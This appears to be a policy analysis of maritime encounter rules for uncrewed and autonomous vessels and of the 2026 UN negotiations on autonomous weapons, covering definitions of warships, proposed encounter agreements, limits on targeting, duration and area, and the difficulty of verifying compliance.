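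The crew next looks for lights and signals. A disabled ship shows two red lights at night or two black balls by day. A boat that has lost its operator but still steers well doesn't count as disabled, and no standard signal exists for its condition.

The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) has a rule against aiming weapons at other ships because sailors who see a gun pointed at them may think they are about to die and fire first. An uncrewed boat has no sailors aboard to react this way. Depending on how its owner programmed it, its software may not detect the gun at all, or may treat a fire-control radar as the start of an attack. The rule against shining lights at a ship's bridge serves no purpose if the boat has no bridge. The rule on lasers remains more useful because it covers damage to equipment as well as injury to people, so it would protect the boat's cameras.

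If they collide, CUES leaves commanders and masters responsible for their own neglect, but this boat has no master aboard. The operator, the officer who sent the boat out, or whoever approved the software could be held responsible. Lawfare, an American legal site, treats a commander's responsibility for an uncrewed vessel's violations as an open question. The lack of a crew would also complicate a complaint under the 1972 procedure, which depends on a record of which signals each crew sent and whether the other acknowledged them.

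The 1972 agreement may not apply to an uncrewed boat, because it defines ships and aircraft as manned. CNAS (2024) notes that the Russian pilots who harassed an American MQ-9 drone in 2023 would have violated it "if the aircraft had been crewed". CUES includes uncrewed aircraft by name, but not uncrewed boats. It defines a naval auxiliary as a non-warship under military control on government service, without mentioning a crew, so a government could argue that an uncrewed boat qualifies.

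### Whether an uncrewed boat can be a warship

Under Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship must belong to a state's armed forces, carry that state's markings, have a commissioned officer in command, and be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". In *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships*, Imura considers it uncertain whether uncrewed vessels meet this definition.

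RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, takes the strict view that a vessel without a crew cannot be a warship (RSIS, 2024). It adds that Article 94 requires ships to have crews, so a maritime drone may not even count as a ship.

Others reply that a crew can man a vessel from a building ashore, and *From technology to law* describes the meaning of "manned" as disputed. The definition's history supports this view, since it goes back to 1907 rules on converting merchant ships into warships, whose drafters wanted to prevent a return to privateering. They wanted there to be someone a navy could discipline, and a sailor at a remote console fits that purpose quite well. The argument is weaker for a boat that has searched for targets alone for a week, because its only link to naval discipline may be the officer who launched it.

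Whether an uncrewed vessel counts as a warship matters less in peacetime than the dispute suggests, because state-owned ships on non-commercial government service are immune from other states' jurisdiction either way. The United States relies on this immunity and treats at least some uncrewed craft as ships, according to Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*. It protested on those grounds in December 2016, when a Chinese navy crew lifted an American underwater drone out of the South China Sea. China said it had picked up an unidentified device to keep shipping safe and returned it five days later, but neither government gave up its legal position.

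The warship label matters more in war, because only warships may stop, search and capture merchant ships. On the strict reading, an uncrewed boat could not lawfully seize a tanker running a blockade, though a crewed destroyer could still use the boat as a weapon or a scout. The Lowy Institute warns in *South China Sea's Next Legal Frontier* that a state without such boats might accuse its enemy of breaking the laws of war by using them, and then retaliate. It expects practice to settle the question eventually, as it did for submarines, which some governments also tried to exclude.

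### Have the rules weakened?

People who say that norms at sea are collapsing often group together very different kinds of conduct. Some of it breaks a rule that clearly applied, but much of the rest is either not covered by any rule on encounters or falls within an exception.

The clearest breaches are attacks on neutral merchant ships. CUES and the 1972 agreement do not cover these attacks, but the law of naval warfare protects such ships unless they give up that protection, for example by taking part in the fighting. The Houthis broke this rule repeatedly in the Red Sea, and attackers around the Strait of Hormuz are still breaking it. It is much less clear that the rule has weakened. Iran and Iraq attacked more than 400 merchant ships in the 1980s, so any claim of decline depends on starting from a quieter decade.

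On most readings, closing the Strait of Hormuz breaches the law of the sea. The Law of the Sea Convention bars coastal states from suspending passage through straits used for international shipping. Iran signed the convention but never ratified it, and argues that the right of passage belongs only to states that joined. The United States has not ratified it either, but regards its navigation rules as binding customary law. Both governments held these positions long before the war, when their legal disagreement became a physical confrontation.

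The American blockade is different because blockade is an accepted method of war if a navy declares it, can enforce it and applies it to ships of every flag. The US Navy has met these conditions. Whether the United States had a right to start the war is a separate question.

Large merchant ships on international voyages must broadcast their identity by transponder, but the master may switch it off if broadcasting would endanger the ship. Most crews can fairly claim that exception in the strait, which is full of drones and mines, so crossing with the transponder off is not necessarily a sign that the rules are weakening. The exception does not cover tankers hiding from sanctions, but a warship's radar cannot distinguish them from ships that have a valid safety reason.

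The rules on jamming satellite navigation were never strong. States have agreed not to interfere harmfully with one another's radio services, but they remain largely free to use military equipment as they choose. The 1972 agreement bans intentional interference with the other side's communications, but it isn't clear that this covers navigation signals. In June 2025 the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided near the Strait of Hormuz during heavy jamming. The jamming may not have caused the collision, which the United Arab Emirates blamed on a navigational misjudgement, but it took away one of the aids crews use to avoid collisions.

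#### The South China Sea

The best evidence that the rules have weakened comes from encounters between aircraft over the South China Sea. On 21 September 2023 a Chinese fighter came within 50 feet of an American aircraft, according to ICAS's *Maritime Affairs Program (MAP) Handbill Spotlight*. That autumn the Pentagon said it had counted more than 180 risky intercepts in two years, more than in the previous ten years. The Pentagon's count uses American standards, and the increase may partly reflect more flights. After a close pass in August 2014, China insisted that its fighter had kept a safe distance, a claim that is hard to refute because the rules don't define a safe distance. Still, 50 feet is not safe by any ordinary standard, and both governments had accepted the rules.

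At sea, the new rules seemed to help at first. In 2015, according to Marine Link, US officials credited them with preventing further incidents as severe as those of 2013 and 2014, though the officials had an interest in praising agreements they had just made. But Chinese warships came dangerously close to American destroyers in 2018 and 2023. The Center for Maritime Strategy contrasted the 2023 encounter, which involved the USS Chung-Hoon, with the memorandum's requirement to keep a safe distance. CNAS regards such close approaches as violations of the collision regulations as well.

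Much of the roughest conduct comes from China's coast guard and maritime militia. An article for SPIL Mumbai, a law students' society, lists ramming, blocking and the use of water cannon. CUES, the rule people usually mention, doesn't cover any of this because it applies only to naval ships and aircraft. The collision regulations bind every vessel, so a coast guard cutter that rams a fishing boat has broken them.

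The rules also leave a gap where countries disagree about whose waters or airspace they are in. CNAS expects China to believe that an incident took place in its own sea or airspace even where the United States sees international waters. Michael O'Hanlon, an American defence scholar quoted by Marine Link, said the rules were meant only to avert accidents by reckless or overly assertive captains "in open waters". They can do little about a captain whose government has ordered him to push the other ship out.

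Better drafting would help with drones, coast guards and navigation signals, where the text has gaps. It would not help much with the intercepts unless the new text set a numerical limit that video could prove a pilot had broken.

### The proposed autonomous incidents agreement

Several researchers want a version of the 1972 agreement for uncrewed craft. In CNAS (2021), Horowitz and Scharre cited the original as a precedent. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* argues that the time is right because the technology is mature enough to matter but new enough for states to influence how they use it. The 2024 CNAS report has the most detailed plan, written mainly for the United States and China. The proposals have four main parts.

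- **Marking.** Uncrewed craft would carry standard lights, signals or digital broadcasts, including one for a craft whose owner has lost control of it.
- **Declared areas.** States would agree on places where they will not send armed uncrewed craft. The areas could resemble the "special caution areas" in a 1989 US-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities.
- **Behaviour.** Uncrewed craft would follow the ordinary traffic rules and have a working radio frequency where feasible. Neither side would blind the other's navigation and collision-avoidance sensors, and neither would put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft.
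- **Notification.** A navy that lost control of a craft would say so at once, and the two sides would exchange information after an incident.

The destroyer's crew would have learned from a lost-control signal why nobody was answering, but not whether the boat was dangerous.

CNAS suggests starting with a declaration by the United States and friendly members of CUES, then making small changes to the US-China arrangements, and only then negotiating something broader. Civilian regulators are moving slowly. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, had planned voluntary guidance on autonomous ships for 2025 and binding rules for 2028, but later postponed both.

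#### Secrecy

Navies object that declaring an operating area reveals where their craft are. This is a serious problem for scouts, which are useful partly because the enemy doesn't know where to look for them. Declaring where armed craft will not go reveals much less. An agreement could also leave out underwater drones, just as the 1972 agreement covers submarines only on the surface. That would make it easier to sign, but it would not help in cases like Iran's capture of the American Dive-LD in September 2026.

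#### Verification

CNAS sorts possible terms by whether the other side could check them. A navy can observe a craft's position, speed, lights and broadcasts, and sometimes whether it carries weapons. The navy can't readily tell whether a craft is autonomous or remotely controlled, how it will respond to an attack, or how many others are in the area.

This is a problem for the proposal, because nobody could verify a light that means "autonomous". A light that means "nobody aboard" would be easier to check at close range, and probably more useful to a captain. It seems better to base the agreement on what craft visibly do. For example, a rule that uncrewed boats must stay a mile from a warship works whether a remote operator or software is steering.

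That revives the old Soviet request for fixed distances. These suit machines better than they suited captains, because a programmer can enter a number but not "safe distance", and radar can show which vessel broke the limit. At a closing speed of 50 knots, however, a one-mile limit gives the warship's crew only 72 seconds to respond before the boat reaches them. A three-mile limit gives them about three and a half minutes, but ships could not keep to it in the Strait of Hormuz, where each shipping lane is two miles wide, so the distance would have to vary with the place.

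China may resist verification in any form. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) describes China's record on verification as mixed. Chinese experts tend to think that inspections favour the stronger side and that trust should come before verification, whereas Western governments hope to build trust through verification. China also prefers multilateral arrangements, which is a reason to start from the multilateral Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES).

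#### Exploitation by a rival

A rival could take advantage of predictable craft. If an uncrewed boat always gives way, a rival can use a few fishing boats to herd it in any direction. A rival can also charge at it repeatedly to learn how it reacts, which CNAS calls collecting "stimulative intelligence". But rivals can already do both, and an agreement need only cover how a craft steers and can leave out when it shoots.

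Marking a craft with a light to show that nobody is aboard might also invite an attack, since officers in Lin-Greenberg's survey were much more willing to fire on a drone than on a crewed aircraft. A rival who saw a lost-control signal would also know that the craft was easy to capture. But a captain who saw the uncrewed light would know that destroying the boat would kill no one, and its absence would be a reason to hold fire. Owners would therefore have an incentive to leave the light off, or to put it on a boat full of sailors and blame the other side for the deaths. The agreement would need to treat false marking as a serious violation.

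Even a good agreement may not last through a crisis. The CNAS proposal would let either side suspend everything except the nuclear clause at any time. This makes the agreement easier to sign, but a government that used this option in a crisis would alarm its rival when that is most dangerous. CNAS also tested the measures in a tabletop exercise simulating a crisis, and the results suggest that they may be ineffective in a full-blown one, according to a summary in War on the Rocks. One reason is that governments may want to use uncrewed craft as a step short of risking lives. The stronger argument for the agreement is that it could prevent some of the accidents that start crises.

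### Who stands outside

The rules have the most members where they demand the least of warships.

| Arrangement | Who has joined | Who or what is outside |
|---|---|---|
| Collision regulations | Nearly all seafaring states | Armed groups such as the Houthis, which cannot join |
| Law of the Sea Convention | Most states, including China | The United States and Israel; Iran has signed but not ratified |
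| 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement | The United States and Russia; by Raynova's account, ten similar agreements also existed by 2016 | China and Iran in their dealings with the United States; submerged submarines; uncrewed craft |
| CUES | 21 countries, including China, Russia and the United States | Iran, India, Pakistan and North Korea; coast guards and militias. Taiwan reportedly follows it without having joined |
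| US-China memorandum and air rules | The two countries' armed forces | Everyone else, including Japan and the Philippines |
| Southeast Asian guidelines for military aircraft (2018) | The ten members of ASEAN, the regional bloc; the United States and China endorsed them in principle | Iran, Pakistan, North Korea and Taiwan |

The last row comes from the South China Morning Post's *China, US defence chiefs agree to Asean rules on encounters between warplanes*, which notes that the guidelines are not binding.

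The United States and Iran have no published encounter agreement, although their forces meet in the strait every day. Any agreement would have to include the Revolutionary Guard's navy, because one with Iran's regular navy alone would not cover most of the boats and drones.

Armed groups cannot sign treaties, but they sometimes accept narrower agreements. In May 2025 Oman brokered a truce under which the Houthis and the United States stopped attacking each other. The truce covered American ships in the Red Sea but not other countries' shipping, and in July the Houthis sank two Greek-operated cargo ships within a few days of each other.

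## Negotiating international limits on autonomous weapons

States are discussing in Geneva whether to restrict autonomous weapons themselves, separately from encounter codes, which cover how craft behave when they meet. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that 128 countries have ratified. Its members add protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each country chooses which protocols to join.

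The members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a new protocol. Anything they agree on has the support of the countries that build the weapons, including the United States, Russia and China, but it can be no stricter than the most reluctant member will accept.

### What the experts agreed

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether it would be a treaty or something weaker. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

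The experts had to define the weapons under discussion. Their December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a system that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Shortly before the group adopted its report, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what it was designed for. According to a UN transcript, he also said that attackers have chosen the target if they pick out a particular formation, but not if they specify a class of objects and the machine selects among them. The American directive makes almost the same distinction. On the chair's reading, Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot all fit the description because each has an automatic mode.

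The report affirms that complying with the law of war requires human control and judgment, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the experts, partly at the insistence of Russia and the United States, dropped references to ethics, to design and development, and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. They also narrowed the scope from all international law to the law of war.

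A day earlier, In den Bosch had removed a paragraph against making or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully, according to the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the talks. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal but accepted the text.

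States that joined the consensus also disagree about what the wording means. Türkiye joined on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations, doesn't require constant human control, and still allows a weapon to protect itself within limits that a person has authorised. It opposes any use of the report as a step towards a treaty.

### The conference of November 2026

The treaty's members met from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference's president told reporters that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop" (Yeni Şafak). The verb also appears as "elaborate" in English-language reports.

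Early on 21 November the members gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 the experts are to recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews. Because the members will still decide by consensus, any current opponent of a binding protocol will be able to block it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open.

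The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Russia had set out its reasons in September, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. The Russian delegate saw no convincing case for more restrictions, said autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and wanted each state to decide how to keep human control. He also called it counterproductive to discuss the subject in any other forum. Keeping the subject out of other forums would confine it to one where Russia has a veto.

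By September, 70 of the convention's 128 members supported moving to negotiations on a binding text. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted 66 a month earlier. By the end of the conference it counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty, though that figure may include countries outside the convention. Campaigners had asked for a protocol within a year (Human Rights Watch, 2026) and called the result watered down. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and helps victims of war, regretted a missed opportunity.

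China's position is less clear. In September it welcomed the experts' report, supported developing rules within the convention and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone, but did not call for a treaty. The UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records that China abstained in 2023, when a committee of the General Assembly first voted on autonomous weapons. China defines an unacceptable weapon so narrowly that it could support a ban on "unacceptable" weapons without giving up much. By joining the consensus in September, it accepted a far broader description, though only as a working one.

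In October 2026 the same General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the convention's members to negotiate rules. allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea, so China did not vote against the call.

In 2026, about as many countries voted for a much stronger demand as had supported the earlier resolutions. The 2023 resolution, which received 164 votes, mainly asked the Secretary-General for a report. The 2025 version, which 156 countries supported, referred only to finishing the elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots (2025)). The United States voted in favour in 2023 but was against the 2026 demand.

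The UN General Assembly cannot require states to negotiate, but a majority there could start treaty talks that no single country could block. States banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997 by negotiating outside the consensus process of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and the United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way could bind more than a hundred countries and still not cover most of the forces likely to meet at sea.

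### Testing the proposed limits

The December 2025 draft would require states to limit what types of target a weapon can attack by itself, for how long, over what area and how many times. It would also require human control and a way to deactivate the weapon. The experts changed the wording before September, so the draft shows the kinds of limits they discussed, not the final terms. The group's 2023 report had already called for limits on targets, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

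These limits work differently across weapons such as a ship's missile defence in automatic mode, an armed uncrewed boat that patrols for weeks, and a swarm of 50 one-way attack drones looking for missile launchers.

#### Types of target

The ICRC (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to targets that are military "by nature". These would include warships and missile launchers but not a fishing boat used to lay mines, because the boat is a military target only through its use.

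Missile defence passes this test easily, since an anti-ship missile is always a military target. The swarm passes in principle, provided its software can tell a launcher from a lorry. In a place like the Strait of Hormuz, where attackers hide among smugglers' boats, the patrol boat would have to refer many contacts to a person instead of engaging them on its own. That seems a good result, because those are the contacts a machine is most likely to misidentify.

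The ban on targeting people protects sailors less than it might seem to, because a weapon that sinks a crewed warship is aimed at the ship rather than at its crew.

#### Duration and area

A time limit on permission to attack would barely restrict a drone swarm, because its batteries may last less than an hour anyway. A ship may need missile defence for months, so its crew would have to keep renewing the permission. An autonomous patrol boat, which is useful because it can stay at sea, could still patrol for weeks but would attack only during a short period that a commander has approved.

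Suppose the boat meets four harmless craft an hour and wrongly attacks one in 1,000. If it has permission to attack for an hour, the chance of a wrongful attack is about 0.4%. If the permission lasts a week, it meets 672 craft:

Chance of at least one wrongful attack = 1 − 0.999^672 ≈ 49%

Confining its attacks to an area with a tenth of that traffic would cut the weekly figure to about 6.5%. These inputs are invented, but they show that limits on time and area work the same way, by reducing the number of harmless craft the weapon has to classify.

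The draft also refers to a "defined perimeter". For missile defence, this perimeter has to move with the ship, which can travel 480 nautical miles in a day at 20 knots. The boat and the swarm can keep to a fixed area only while they have an accurate position, and jamming of satellite navigation can put them outside it without their software detecting the error. A narrow strait may have no quiet area to assign.

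#### Number of attacks

If the same boat may attack only once before a person renews its permission, the chance of a wrongful attack in a week is still 49%. The limit prevents a second wrongful attack, which mainly helps to avoid escalation, because a second attack would make it harder to believe that the first was an accident.

A low limit on the number of attacks a missile defence system can make could be fatal, because an enemy could get through by sending one more missile than the limit allows. It would also achieve little, since destroying a missile harms nobody. For a swarm of 50 drones, the effect of a limit depends on what counts as one weapon. Each drone can attack only once, so a limit of one attack per drone would still allow 50 attacks. To restrict the swarm, the limit would have to apply to all the drones launched on one order.

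#### Supervision and the ability to stop

A person can supervise missile defence, but may have three seconds in which to object. One supervisor would need more than eight minutes to check all 50 drones in the swarm at ten seconds each. Supervising the patrol boat is practical while its radio link works. Requiring it to hold its fire without a link would protect fishing boats, but would also let an enemy stop it from firing by jamming the link.

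An autonomous weapon is easiest to stop aboard a ship, where the crew can switch the system off and can destroy some missiles in flight. With a swarm, the order has to reach every drone. If each of 50 drones independently has a 98% chance of receiving it, there is a 64% chance that at least one carries on. The draft accepts either a way to deactivate the weapon in time or a mechanism that makes it disable or destroy itself. A patrol boat could meet that requirement with only a timer that disables it, which would leave its owner unable to call off an attack that had already begun.

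### What these limits leave out

All of these limits are meant to support compliance with the law of war, which protects civilians and lets each side attack the other's warships. An automatic attack on a rival's destroyer could comply with every limit and still widen a conflict. The law of war also does not generally forbid shooting down an allied aircraft by mistake, as the Patriot air defense system did in 2003. The December draft addresses such accidents only indirectly, through provisions for understandable displays, instructions and training to reduce unintended engagements.

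The UN General Assembly named escalation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks in its 2025 resolution, but the experts' new mandate concerns the law of war. A limit written to slow escalation would be different from one based on that law. It might allow automatic fire at incoming missiles but require a person's approval for any attack on a crewed ship, a command post or a submarine that could be carrying nuclear weapons.

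### Voluntary commitments

Governments have also made promises outside the convention. In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on military AI and autonomy. Countries that endorse it promise legal reviews, testing, training and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The declaration has no expiry date and no means of enforcement.

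US enthusiasm for such efforts seems to have faded. In December 2025 the United States was one of five countries to vote against a General Assembly resolution on military AI, which did little more than arrange informal discussions and passed with 167 votes in favor, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

A series of summits on responsible military AI has also lost support from the major powers. The United States and China both endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the summit's document but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China were not among them.

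In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government stated this in one sentence of its account of their meeting, so there is no agreement to renew or withdraw from, and neither side defined "control".

A year later the General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command, control and communications systems, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, and China did not. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* calls this resolution and the one on military AI pioneering. The American vote suggests that the United States would resist turning the 2024 statement into a broader rule. It doesn't prove that Washington has abandoned the statement, because the resolution covers much more than the decision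 to launch. A government might want a president to make that decision and still want AI to help detect an attack.

### Whether existing law is enough

Russia and Türkiye argue that the law of war already covers every weapon. An attacker must distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid excessive harm and take precautions. If an attacker cannot meet these requirements with a particular machine, using it is already illegal. New rules might also forbid weapons that would hit fewer civilians than the ones they replace.

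Austria replied in September that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. A dispute among lawyers supports this. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, examines the duty to verify targets in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). An attacker has to gather information, assess its reliability, decide whether that kind of object is a lawful target, and confirm that the particular object being attacked is one. Before launch, an operator can judge whether a category of object, such as mobile rocket launchers, is a lawful target. But only the weapon, once it is over the area, can confirm that it has detected a launcher and not a civilian vehicle such as an ice-cream van.

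The ICRC holds that people must make the legal judgments and cannot delegate them. When users activate an autonomous weapon, they must be satisfied that every strike it might make will be lawful, because nobody intervenes afterwards. The ICRC therefore wants tight limits on time, area and targets. Sari objects that users have nothing specific to verify at activation, so the ICRC's principle would imply that all autonomous weapons are illegal, which the ICRC does not claim.

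He proposes letting machines carry out parts of the duty where operators can predict and later account for what the machines do. In other cases, a weapon can return the decision to a person, which takes time, or break off the attack whenever civilians or civilian objects might be harmed, which could be nearly always in a busy strait. The experts removed the references to predictability and traceability from their report ten days after he published this proposal.

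Both sides accept that existing law applies, but they disagree about who has to verify a target and when. A navy that programs a patrol boat needs to know this, which is a good reason for more detailed rules, though they need not all be in a treaty. Blanchard, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, blames part of the deadlock on treating a binding treaty as the only question. More detailed law would not have prevented every known mistake, because the duty to verify was already clear for a fixed building like the school in Minab.

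### Checking whether anyone complies

Arms control has usually relied on things that inspectors can count or measure. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20, which looked the same from outside as the SS-25. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, as Fujimoto and Benz recount. No comparable measurement exists for AI, and methods for looking inside a neural network are not yet good enough to convince experts on both sides.

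Human control is even harder to inspect, because it depends on software settings and on what people do. A patrol boat looks the same whether an officer must approve each shot or nobody is watching, and its owner can switch between the two after the inspectors leave. An owner who shows inspectors the code may also reveal how to deceive the boat's sensors. Inspectors also could not tell whether an officer who approves each shot is exercising any judgment.

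Rivals could check some limits better than others.

| Limit | Main benefit | What a rival could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | Protects civilians | What the weapon hit, afterwards |
| Duration | Protects civilians; also ends a clash that nobody is controlling | Launch and return, but not when permission to attack expires |
| Area | Protects civilians; can also keep weapons away from a rival's forces | The craft's position |
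| Number of attacks | Slows escalation | Shots fired, but not whether a person approved them |
| Supervision | Both, if the supervisor has time | Almost nothing |
| Ability to stop | Both, but mostly slows escalation | A demonstration on a craft that the owner has chosen |

A digital fingerprint could show that a weapon's software had not changed, but the same program can run in several modes, so inspectors would also need a trustworthy record of the settings.

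The December draft asks each state to investigate and report incidents through its internal mechanisms, and does not provide for inspectors. Such investigations may reveal little. The Pentagon, for example, has not published its investigation of the Minab strike.

States can respect a rule that nobody verifies. They have largely kept to the convention's 1995 ban on blinding lasers, even though it has no inspections. But armed forces could easily do without blinding lasers, and few navies would say they could easily do without automatic missile defence.
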